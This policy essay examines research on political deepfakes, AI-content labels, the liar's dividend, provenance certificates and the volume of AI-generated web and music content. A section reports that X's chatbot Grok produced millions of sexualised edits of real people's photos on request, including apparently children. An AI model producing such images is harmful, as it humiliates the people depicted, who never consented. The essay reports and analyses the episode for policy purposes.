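Two of the deepfakes that researchers have tested showed real politicians, which avoids the problem of invented characters. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) ran a three-part experiment over a week in 2021, reported in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. Petrova (2026) describes the method and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

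More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part. Some of the Americans saw a fake video in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. Some of the Dutch saw a fake video in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigrants. Others saw genuine political speeches.

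People found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. The Pelosi video didn't make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. It made them even less likely to believe the footage but didn't restore the politician's reputation. Advice on spotting false news, shown before the video, had almost no effect.

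Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, so a single video attacking a politician months before a vote is less worrying than one released the day before, or a steady stream of them. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even worse of her, without finding it more believable.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, found that plausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat were more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. A rule that mainly tests whether content could pass for real may therefore miss some of the more damaging deepfakes. However, the implausible deepfakes may have done more damage simply because their statements were more offensive.

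Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The videos did substantial damage to reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. This may differ from the Pelosi and Buma result because of the kind of accusation or the way the journalists wrote the corrections. Either way, a fact-check gives people much more information than a notice that AI made the video.

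### When a labelled argument persuades

AI-written arguments can also persuade people who know that AI wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels didn't make AI-written policy messages less persuasive. The details of their experiment help show whether the labels failed.

Each of the 1,601 Americans read a message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for what users post. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm opinions. AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message and others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

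The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The change was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger). The label could therefore have had a small effect in either direction, but it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the persuasion. The exception was older people, whom the messages moved about three points less when the label named AI than when it named a human expert. Disbelief can't explain why the label made so little difference overall, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

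If a reader learns that AI wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines, checks the reasoning and agrees with it, the label has helped them make an informed decision, which is what the European Commission says it should do. A label that made people reject accurate, well-argued messages would be worse.

The result is a failure only if labels are expected to protect people from manipulation. The researchers had removed errors from the messages, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to labelled messages full of errors. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain one, and attitudes to AI have probably changed since the researchers collected the data in 2024.

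A label also leaves out facts that a viewer would need to recognise manipulation. *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews with 72 people in India and Taiwan, describes Indian videos that AI tailored to the viewer's caste and occupation. A viewer might want to know who paid for the video and what other people were told, but a "generated with AI" label includes neither fact.

### Political images that nobody is meant to believe

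Much political AI content makes no attempt to pass for real. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by how realistic they were and how they portrayed their subject:

| | Flattering | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| **Unrealistic** | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Of the 70 items, which came from a database of incidents, more than three-quarters were openly unrealistic, and only about one in nine was the realistic attack that most people associate with "deepfake". These proportions may not hold across the whole internet, but they are consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's review of election deepfakes.

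Such images come from both American parties. Wack and colleagues mention one that Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, used to criticise President Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom, and others in which the White House portrayed Trump as a Jedi and as Superman. *Why AI-generated slopaganda works* (Elgan, 2026) describes a series that Trump posted over the Labor Day weekend in September 2026, including pictures of him attacking Canada's prime minister during a hockey game. People can enjoy these pictures without believing the fight took place, and by posting them they show friends which side they are on.

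In *Generative Propaganda*, the political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav says his team deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon. Viewers could see that AI had made it, he said, but those who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Other Indian creators had legal reasons to disclose their use of AI. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, began putting a visible watermark on his work after a scandal over a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. A labelling rule would require little that creators like Shrivastav and Jadoun don't already do.

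People profit from AI images of invented women in military uniform, according to Ainauten's *'They feel true'*, a summary of a March 2026 Guardian report. Researchers quoted in the report warn that these images help to idealise Trump even among viewers who know the women aren't real.

It is harder to say whether any of this is harmful. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians as heroes and monsters, and mockery is a normal part of politics. In Raw Story's *'Right-wing fantasy'* (2026), the media researcher Alice Marwick argues that AI changes this by letting the American right instantly "bring its inflammatory rhetoric to life". In India, people interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* feared that propaganda could set off violence between religious groups or castes. An obviously artificial picture could contribute to such violence, but so could a painted poster with the same message. The problem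 is the message, which a label about the picture's origin doesn't address.

There is also little direct evidence of how much these images influence people. The Pelosi and Buma experiments used fairly realistic videos, and people may respond differently to unrealistic images, such as one of a politician dressed as a Jedi. Wack and colleagues call for more research on the risks of unrealistic content.

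### The Grok images

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of harm without deception. In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of the instructions. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone who saw the original post could tell that AI had made the picture, and a label would have added little.

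The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images over 11 days. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised.

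With such a large sample, chance could shift that total by only about 30,000 images either way. Classification errors and the definition of "sexualised" matter more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, but that figure is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

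CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or instructions or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes all three million as non-consensual. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted a picture of himself in a bikini, so at least one subject didn't object. But if even a tenth of the images were non-consensual, that would be about 300,000 in 11 days.

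Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes some of the victims, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a schoolgirl whose "before-school selfie" someone had turned into a picture of her in a bikini. The girl's classmates could pass the picture round and laugh at her even if they knew it was fake. She has lost control over how other people see her body, and an AI label doesn't restore it.

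People can also use a sexualised image to belittle a politician such as Busch in public. The image contains no accusation, so a fact-checker would have no claim to correct.

### What labels can still do

Labels are still useful because some people see an image without the context that shows it is synthetic. According to Engadget, CCDH found that some of Grok's images remained available at their own web addresses after X had removed the posts. Someone who followed a direct link, such as a future employer, wouldn't see the post that showed the image's origin and might take it for a real photograph. A visible mark inside the image could prevent that mistake, though the victim would still be humiliated.

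Whether content is openly synthetic also depends on the viewer. Al Yafai (2026) argues in *Slopaganda Comes of Age* that Trump's supporters now take his memes literally as well as seriously. Some of Trump's Labor Day pictures were easier to believe than the hockey fight. One appeared to show the actor Robert De Niro, a well-known critic of Trump, supporting him, and a label on it could correct a misunderstanding.

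The confession experiments support labels too. A warning that removes 63% of a false accusation's effect is worth having if the video is going to stay online anyway. But some laws, such as Washington State's on election advertising, excuse the person responsible for a fake if it carries a disclosure. If disclosed fakes still do about a third of the damage, a court should be able to consider what the video accused the candidate of, as well as whether it carried a disclosure.

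### Consent, removal and liability

A consent rule suits sexual deepfakes better than a disclosure rule, because the harm comes from making and sharing the image against the person's wishes. The company that runs the generator can apply a consent rule before the image exists. Particle.news reports that X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added further technical blocks days later. Charging for the feature did not establish whether the people pictured had consented. Software can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed, so the safest approach is to refuse all sexualised edits of real people, though this also turns away some users who want pictures of themselves.

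The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images without explicit consent takes this approach. Many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear, so a law limited to nudity would not cover them.

Removal helps when prevention fails, but the removal duty in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act began only in May 2026, after the Grok episode. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Removal also has to include the image file, since deleting only the post can leave the picture online. CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, far too many for a system that relies on individual complaints.

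Liability gives companies a reason to act before anyone complains. The company responsible for Grok was easy to identify because xAI, which developed it, also ran the platform where the images appeared. *Generative Propaganda* found that the threat of legal trouble does much less to restrain anonymous or foreign groups. A person who makes sexual images at home with an open model would be similarly hard to reach, although the platforms that host the images would not be.

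Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that governments consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes that misrepresent what someone said or did. This has some appeal for a fabricated confession attributed to a real person, where defamation law may already apply. But it would endanger political satire, as the court's objections to California's election deepfake law show. Wack and colleagues also warn against treating satire like a malicious attack from abroad.

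A rule against depicting politicians without their consent would ban most political cartoons. Limiting the rule to sexual images would protect Busch and still let people mock her policies.

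## Evidence on authentic media dismissed as fake

AI can also do harm when no one has fabricated, altered or miscaptioned anything, because people may dismiss a genuine recording if they know that software could have produced something like it. Labelling rules can't fix this directly, because a genuine video has no AI origin to disclose. But they may affect it indirectly, because the labels people see on other content may change whether they believe a genuine video.

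### The liar's dividend

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, gave the name *liar's dividend* to the benefit a person gains by calling a true recording fake. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deepfakes become convincing, and the public hears about them.
2. People learn that a realistic recording may be false.
3. Someone caught on a genuine recording says that it is a deepfake.
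4. Some people are no longer sure, so the accused person escapes some of the blame.

The liar's dividend therefore grows with "success in educating the public" about deepfakes. This is a problem for transparency rules, because regularly seeing AI labels reminds people that realistic pictures can be synthetic. Chesney and Citron also expect people to use the existence of deepfakes selectively, as an excuse to reject whatever they would rather not believe.

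People dismissed genuine recordings as fake before deepfakes were common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. The liar's dividend argument therefore depends on whether false claims of fakery help the people who make them, and whether they help more than an ordinary denial would.

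### Experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues tested both in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. They used real incidents in which four politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. They chose politicians who no longer held or sought office, to avoid influencing a real vote.

Four of the experiments followed the same plan:

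1. Participants read a report of one scandal. In two of the experiments, some watched it on video instead.
2. Some saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a reply, invented by the researchers, which claimed that the story was false or the video a deepfake.
3. They said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

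| Version of the reply | Effect on support after a text report | Effect on support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | Up 0.17 standard deviations | No clear effect in either experiment |
| My opponents are behind this | Up 0.21 standard deviations | No clear effect in 2021; up 0.14 in November 2022 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read a report and saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply. The replies also had an effect on people from the opposing party, though a smaller one.

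The weak results for video are reassuring, since deepfakes were the original worry. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video. The politician only had to deny the story after a text report, but had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake after a video, which is a bolder claim.

Video may also have since lost some of this protection. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the November 2022 experiment, where one of the replies did work against video. Schiff and colleagues can't say whether greater awareness caused the change, because that experiment also took place just after an election and used a different survey panel. All five experiments predate current video generators, which make the excuse much more plausible.

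The remaining experiment compared different replies, using 2,996 people and only text reports. A claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, and by 0.06 more than a simple denial, though the second difference could have been due to chance. So the experiments show that lying about a scandal can increase support, but they provide little evidence that a claim of fakery works better than "I never said it". Simple denials may also work better than they used to because people are less sure what to trust, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no earlier period for comparison.

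In the one experiment with a clearly worded question about belief, 44% of people who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw a reply claiming misinformation. The claims didn't reduce general trust in the media. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain, which suggests that a prompt and credible check matters more than whether the public has heard of deepfakes.

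### Recordings that people have called fake

In September 2025, Donald Trump said that AI had made a video of someone throwing items from the White House. His own team had already indicated that the video was real, according to an Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made political video. Disputed recordings rarely have this kind of confirmation from the disputing person's own team.

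In an earlier case, in Sudan in 2023, someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others discussing the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a statement saying that opponents had made the recording with AI, and argued that samples of the speakers' voices were easy to find. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, reports that public investigations found the recording authentic.

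Mohamed then sorted 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have produced the recording. One pointed out that it had satnav directions in the background and two people talking over each other. Others thought Ardol was the sort of person who would say such things.

Ardol's denial gained him almost nothing, at least among the people who commented. But their best argument relied on the limits of AI in 2023, so it gets weaker as voice generators improve. Their other argument, about his character, would have been just as persuasive if the recording had been fake. When a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss attacking civilians, 82.1% of the top comments distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave concerned AI. Most were attacks on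 the person who had posted it or political objections to the story. Mohamed warns that comments are an imperfect guide to what people believe.

People who don't appear in a recording can also wrongly dismiss it as fake. In September 2026, users of X wrote a correction, known as a community note, claiming that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians was fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) established that the video was genuine by finding the original upload from the summer of 2025 and press coverage of the remarks, and by running the upload through six detection tools, all of which classified it as real. The upload and the coverage are probably stronger evidence than the detection results, because detectors can share the same weaknesses.

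Schiff and colleagues describe how a mistaken allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped to spur an attempted coup. The video showed him in good health, so convincing people it was fake would have hurt him.

Some accusations of fakery are too vague to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. He didn't identify the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, published by the commentary site Popular AI (2026). He may well have been right about some of them, but such a general claim also casts doubt on genuine footage of the same riots.

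### Suspicion that spreads to real videos

Warnings about deepfakes could also lead people to dismiss authentic media as fake, even if nobody lies about it. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the UK to watch short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without any warning, one group saw five genuine videos and another saw four genuine videos and a high-quality deepfake. People who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw only genuine videos (34.1%).

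A third group saw the same mixture as the second, after reading that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. When asked to pick out the fakes, only 21.6% chose the deepfake alone. Another 45% chose more than one video, so they accused at least one genuine video of being fake.

The experiment shows that people who are looking for a fake often pick a real video, and that a warning doesn't enable them to tell the difference. It doesn't show that the warning made people suspicious of everything, because no unwarned group answered the same question and the phrase "at least one" encouraged people to choose several.

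Lewis and colleagues also provide a formula for how often such an accusation is right:

P(fake | judged fake) = dπ / [dπ + (1 − r)(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of videos that are fake, d is the share of fakes the viewer recognises, and r is the share of genuine videos the viewer accepts. Suppose d and r are both 65%, roughly the accuracy that earlier research found for people and for leading detectors. If one video in five is fake, 32% of the videos the viewer calls fake will actually be fake. If only one in 50 is fake, about 4% will be. Telling people to be suspicious therefore does the most damage where fakes are rare.

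Participants who had heard of deepfakes before the study were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were no better at telling when a deepfake was present. Similarly, the general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments weakened the effect of a real confession as well as a fake one.

News organisations can lose readers when people mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even when the picture was genuine. The study did not randomly assign that belief, so some of them may already have disliked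 the outlet. Labels slightly reduced these differences but did little to correct mistakes about where the picture came from.

### False labels on real media

An explicit accusation can have a stronger effect than general suspicion. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, called for joint action on climate change. Some then read a false fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the "climate lobby" had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

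Both versions reduced the genuine video's credibility by similar amounts. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the false deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, the effect lasted at least three days. The accusation also lowered credibility among people who first saw it three days after the video.

People found the accusation that the video was a deepfake less believable than the claim that it was inaccurate, but both did equal harm, so an accuser may not need to be very convincing. The accusations did the most damage among people who considered climate change urgent, even though they might be expected to defend the video. Support for the EU's climate policies didn't change, so people can doubt a video without giving up the opinion it expresses.

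A two-word platform label might have less effect than the false fact-check, which gave reasons and looked like journalism. But a label comes from the platform and appears on the post itself, while people have to come across a false fact-check separately.

Platforms have put misleading labels on real pictures. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had labelled their photographs "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them. Meta had applied the label because the editing software recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata. It later changed the label to "AI info" (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*). The new wording is less likely to suggest that the whole picture is synthetic, but it is also less informative when the picture is a complete fabrication.

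More accurate labelling doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and a platform labels half of those but also wrongly labels 1% of the 700 genuine posts. It would show 150 correct labels and seven wrong ones, so about 96% of its labels would be right. That reliability hurts the people whose genuine posts were labelled, because viewers have good reason to trust the platform over the photographer. Quick appeals matter most for pictures of urgent events, since a correction a week later won't bring back the original audience.

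### Why unlabelled content can look more authentic

Labels on some content can also change how people see unlabelled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this *implied authenticity* effect in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six posts had genuine photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. For some participants, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

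Both labels made labelled images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

This side effect isn't necessarily bad. When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked separately at unlabelled genuine photographs and unlabelled AI images, the increase was clear only for the photographs, where greater trust is justified. The increase for AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

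Other evidence is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with a much larger sample, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found only "limited evidence" of the effect. In the experiment that used the false story about a migrant mob at a Birmingham hospital, people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, which would help cheap fakes.

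Telling a platform's users that a missing label doesn't mean a picture is real may not help much. Research on fact-checking labels has found a similar effect, in which unflagged stories seem truer. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

### What a missing mark shows

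Viewers who trust unmarked content more aren't being foolish. If marks are common on AI content, a missing mark is real evidence that a picture is genuine, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let a be the share of all items that are AI-made, and m the share of those that carry a readable mark. Assume that no genuine item carries a mark. There are then two kinds of unmarked item:

- AI-made items without a mark, which make up a(1 − m) of the total.
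- Genuine items, which make up 1 − a.

The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is the first group divided by both together:

P(AI | no mark) = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 items are AI-made, so a = 0.3. If half of the AI-made items carry a mark, 150 of them and 700 genuine items are unmarked, and the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is 150/850, or about 18%. If 90% of the AI-made items carry a mark, only 30 of them are unmarked, and the chance falls to 30/730, or about 4%.

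Better coverage makes unmarked content more credible, including the fakes that remain unmarked. At 90% coverage, a viewer who accepts every unmarked picture as real will be right 96% of the time, and the maker of an unmarked fake benefits from that justified trust.

The fakes that remain unmarked are also unlikely to be a random sample of AI items. Suppose that ten of the 300 AI items are meant to deceive, and that their makers always avoid marks. Raising coverage from 50% to 90% then marks 120 more harmless items and none of the deceptive ones. The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made falls from 18% to 4%, but the chance that it is a deceptive fake rises slightly, from 10 in 850 (1.2%) to 10 in 730 (1.4%). Viewers would have good reason to be more confident that an unmarked item is not AI-made, but they would be no better protected from deception.

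Marking is a weak answer to the liar's dividend because forgers can choose a generator that adds no mark. Suppose a voter thinks a video of a politician has a 50% chance of being fake, then learns that it has no mark. If 90% of such fakes would carry a readable mark, the voter should lower the estimate to about 9%. But the politician can reply that a competent forger would have avoided leaving a mark, which is hard to refute. If the voter accepts this, the missing mark should not change the 50% estimate.

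### Certifying genuine recordings

A certificate made at the moment of recording is a more direct answer to claims that authentic media is fake. If a camera signs a video of a politician taking a bribe, a politician who calls it fake has to explain how a forger obtained a valid signature, and can't just point out that AI can make convincing videos.

Some evidence suggests that positive labels change how people interpret content without a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which put warnings on some false headlines and "Verified" labels on headlines that a fact-checker had confirmed were true. The "Verified" labels removed the extra credibility that unlabelled headlines had gained from the warnings. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might do the same for pictures. But a camera's signature differs from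 the "Verified" labels because it confirms only where a file came from, and viewers could easily take it to mean more.

Very few pictures have such a certificate, and platforms often remove it on upload. California's requirement for camera makers starts only in 2028 and won't cover older devices. For now, a certificate can help a photographer who has one, but a missing certificate is almost no evidence of whether a picture is real.

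Some supporters of provenance want nearly all genuine content to carry it, so that people learn to expect it. In 2019, Chesney and Citron thought authentication systems would have limited use until one became so widespread that the dominant platforms built it into their screening and required it for posting. But wide coverage changes what people can infer from a missing certificate. The table uses the same 1,000 items, 300 of them AI-made, to compare a scheme that only marks AI content with one that only certifies genuine content. It assumes that no mark or certificate is false.

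| Coverage | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made | Chance that an uncertified item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% | 32% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 4% | 81% |

At 90% coverage, only 70 genuine items lack a certificate, along with all 300 AI items, so a careful viewer would be right to doubt any item without one. This is the strongest objection to universal certification. A video of a police beating filmed on an old phone would be easier to dismiss than it is today, because the officers' lawyer could ask why it has no certificate when nearly every genuine video does.

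Marking AI content as well would reduce this problem. If 90% of the AI items carried marks, only 30 would have neither a mark nor a certificate, so 70 of the 100 items with neither would be genuine. But the officers' lawyer could again argue that a forger would have avoided the mark, and the witness would lose this benefit.

Certification also suits some recordings better than others. A press photographer wants credit and can buy a suitable camera, but the person who leaked Ardol's conversation probably wanted to stay anonymous and might have deleted any record that could identify the phone. Chesney and Citron worried about a more intrusive response, in which people who fear deepfakes pay for an "alibi service" that logs their whole lives so they can prove where they were and what they said.

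A cautious policy would therefore treat a certificate as evidence that a recording is authentic, but never treat a missing certificate as evidence that it is fake. Courts and newsrooms can adopt this rule and train people to follow it. Research on missing fact-check labels suggests that ordinary viewers are harder to teach. When a witness's recording has no certificate, someone will still need to find the earliest copy, compare it with other reports of the event and publish the result before the denial spreads too far, as Lead Stories did for the Gibson video.

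## Measurements of volume and what labels can do about it

A genuine recording can also go unnoticed because people have too much else to look at. The European Commission names manipulation at scale as a risk that its transparency rules should reduce, but the duties apply to each output separately, so the total can keep growing even if everyone complies. A website may publish 10,000 articles a day if it labels them all. The labelling laws in China, India and California set no limit on quantity either. Legislators have a good reason not to cap how much people may publish, since a cap would restrict speech far more than a label does.

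### Four ways quantity does harm

A *volume effect* is a harm caused by the quantity of content rather than by any single item. There are at least four kinds, and they need different remedies.

AI content can crowd out other work. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties pro rata, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), so an artist with 1% of all streams gets about 1% of the money. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out that the royalty pool is finite. If bots generate 2% of the streams by playing AI songs and the service pays for them, musicians share the remaining 98% of the money. Labelling the songs wouldn't help, because the bots would play them anyway.

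People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Platforms can easily spot a propagandist who pastes the same message a thousand times, but AI can word the message differently each time.

One operator can also fake a consensus. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, has linked 358 AI-written sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and each independent report doubles the odds that it is true. Five such reports would raise the odds to 32 to 1 (2⁵), a probability of about 97%. If one group runs all five papers, the reader has seen only one independent report, and the probability should be about 67%. An "AI" label on each article wouldn't correct this mistake,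 because it doesn't show who runs the site. Fake comments and reviews may not carry a mark at all, because many are too short for the EU's Code of Practice to require one.

Finally, large numbers of documents can overload institutions that have to read what people send them, such as universities with application essays and courts with filings. Each document takes up staff time even if it is honestly labelled.

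### Web pages and news sites

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, up from under five points a year in the two years before.

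Few web pages disclose whether AI wrote them, so the researchers had to rely on detectors and measure how often these were wrong. They measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of these pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They measured misses on text they knew came from AI. The detector caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English text in one test set, but only 36% of the AI text in other languages.

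These errors can be large enough to change the answer. Let q be the share of pages that a detector flags, f the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and s the share of AI pages it catches. The true share of AI pages, θ, is then:

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector flags 20% of English pages. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages and catches 72% of AI-generated ones, the true share of AI-generated pages is about 23%. If it caught only 36% of them, the true share would be 49%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate model, which adds a second detector for English pages and allows error rates to differ between kinds of page. But their result still depends on the detection rate for AI-generated text, which they measured partly on text from older generators.

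*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, used the same detector. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, much lower than the 32.8% Visokay and colleagues found for pages solely in English. Many pages in any sample are older than ChatGPT, and among dated pages published since its release, Pew's figure was 35%.

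Pew's team used a cutoff that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed. If both teams had sampled the same kinds of page, Pew's detector would need to have caught about 28% of AI pages for the formula to reconcile their results. The exclusion of very short pages may also explain part of the gap. Either way, the range that Visokay and colleagues give, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. But both studies found that the share is rising and is much lower on government and university sites.

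Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with its developer's commercial model on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But both classed most pages as human, so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61.

Broad definitions of AI use make false alarms more common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. One detector, GPTZero, seldom flagged these essays as AI-written, but its false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it classed as "mixed" and accepted less confident results.

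NewsGuard uses a detector and human review to find "AI content farms" among news sites. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. A site counts only if it looks like the work of human journalists and doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. If all these sites added an honest label, NewsGuard's count would fall to zero, even if they kept publishing as many articles.

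*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a journalist's count of more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone. The two counts probably use different definitions, and neither measures how many people read the sites. A content farm can make money without persuading many readers. NewsGuard describes one that falsely claimed Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor, but the story carried advertisements from AT&T, Expedia and other large companies.

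### Songs and videos

The best platform data come from Deezer, a French music streaming service that has run its own AI detector on new tracks since early 2025. These are the company's figures, as WIPO, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, report them:

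| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks received | Share of all new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 a day | 18% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 a day | 39% |
| April 2026 | More than two million a month | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 a day | Over 50% on peak days |

Deezer gives no error rate with these counts. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI music, but the company can't count the songs its detector misses. Deezer also sells the detector, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large and that the tool works. Still, a few detection errors couldn't explain a rise from 18% to half.

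People hardly listen to fully AI-generated music. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If it accounts for 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine streams of it make up 0.3% of the total.

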